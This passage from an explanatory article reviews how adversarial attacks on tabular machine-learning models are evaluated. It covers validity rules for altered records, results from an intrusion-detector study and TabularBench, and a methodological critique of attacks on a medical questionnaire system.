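Auditors need a different rule, which allows changes to immutable columns as long as the resulting record could belong to someone. A 45-year-old applicant cannot become 30, but an auditor may want to know how the model would treat a 30-year-old with an otherwise identical record.

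Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models. Of the 53, 33 kept immutable features fixed, 38 respected data types and valid ranges, and 28 respected relations between columns. Only six considered whether the altered record still had the same meaning. For example, changing "employed" to "unemployed" can justify a refusal. The changed decision then shows that the model's output depends on employment, but it isn't an error.

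### What to do with invalid records

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much the rules matter. They attacked a network intrusion detector that uses two numerical and two categorical features. The detector consists of decision trees, which have no useful gradients, so all the attacks were black-box. For HopSkipJump and BoundaryAttack, the researchers made the records valid only after the attack finished. A2PM, which is designed to respect such rules, produces valid records itself.

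| Attack on 1,000 records | Rules | Predictions changed | After discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| HopSkipJump | applied afterwards | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| BoundaryAttack | none | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| BoundaryAttack | applied afterwards | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| A2PM | built in | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Without rules, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. The last column of the table comes from AURORA, the researchers' evaluation tool, which lowers a success rate when the altered records are far from the originals.

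Neither the raw rate of 81.8% nor the discounted rate of 0.12% measures how often a valid change can flip the prediction. A2PM shows that the true rate is at least 89.2%. Repairing records after an attack can also reverse the flipped predictions, so 42.9% may understate even what HopSkipJump could achieve.

The discount can make a fragile model look robust. On AURORA's scale from 0 to 100, the model's worst-case score was 13 under the attacks with rules and 73 under the attacks without them. Silva and colleagues warn that the higher score reflects unsuitable attacks.

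*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts every invalid record as a failed attack, so an attack that ignores the validity rules makes a model look too robust. Counting invalid records that change the model's prediction as successes would make it look too fragile. The benchmark covers more than 200 neural networks. Among those with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignore the rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that follow them, so no fixed correction can convert one success rate into the other.

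The benchmark measures accuracy only on the class that an attacker wants to escape, so a model that labels every web address as phishing would score 100% with or without an attack. Adversarial training raised TabNet's accuracy under attack on web addresses from 11.0% to 91.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered phishing addresses also rose, from 93.4% to 99.5%. Part of the gain could come from labelling more addresses as phishing, which could be checked by measuring the false-alarm rate.

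CAPGD and CAA have since found wider use. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies both to tabular foundation models.

### A medical questionnaire with 247 rules

Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked a system that chooses which of 50 features from a US health survey to ask about, then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu tested six attacks at seven budgets on 1,000 people whom the system had classified correctly, and used 247 medical rules to keep the altered answers plausible.

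| Attack | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 33.1% | 18.4% | 57.4% |
| Projected gradient | 44.6% | 23.2% | 71.8% |
| AutoAttack | 64.7% | 36.5% | 91.1% |

The averages include budgets that are far too large. Liu scaled every feature to between −1 and 1 and let ε go up to 2.0, enough to change any answer into any other. Even a budget of 0.3 can change a person's age by ten years, and Liu acknowledges that clinicians could easily spot the largest changes. The lowest rates, at the smallest budget of 0.1, are more informative. That budget still allows an age change of more than three years and fractional changes to yes/no answers, unless the rules prevent them.

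It is unclear how many of the altered records are clinically plausible. Liu reports a 97.6% success rate in generating clinically plausible examples, but that figure matches 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and budget passing an initial check, so it isn't the share of altered records that were plausible. Several of the example rules concern blood glucose or blood pressure, which are not among the 50 features.

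Some rules are also too strict. One requires people with COPD, a chronic lung disease, to have smoked or had harmful exposure at work, although some patients have no history of either. Excluding such people can leave real flips uncounted and make the success rate too low.

The search has weaknesses too. The projected gradient attack took 40 steps of ε/40, so a feature could reach its limit only if every step went in the same direction. The paper also describes AutoAttack inconsistently, listing the four standard attacks in the main text but a combination of three others in the appendix. The reported rates could therefore be too high because of implausible answers or too low because of a weak search, and the published figures don't show which error is larger.
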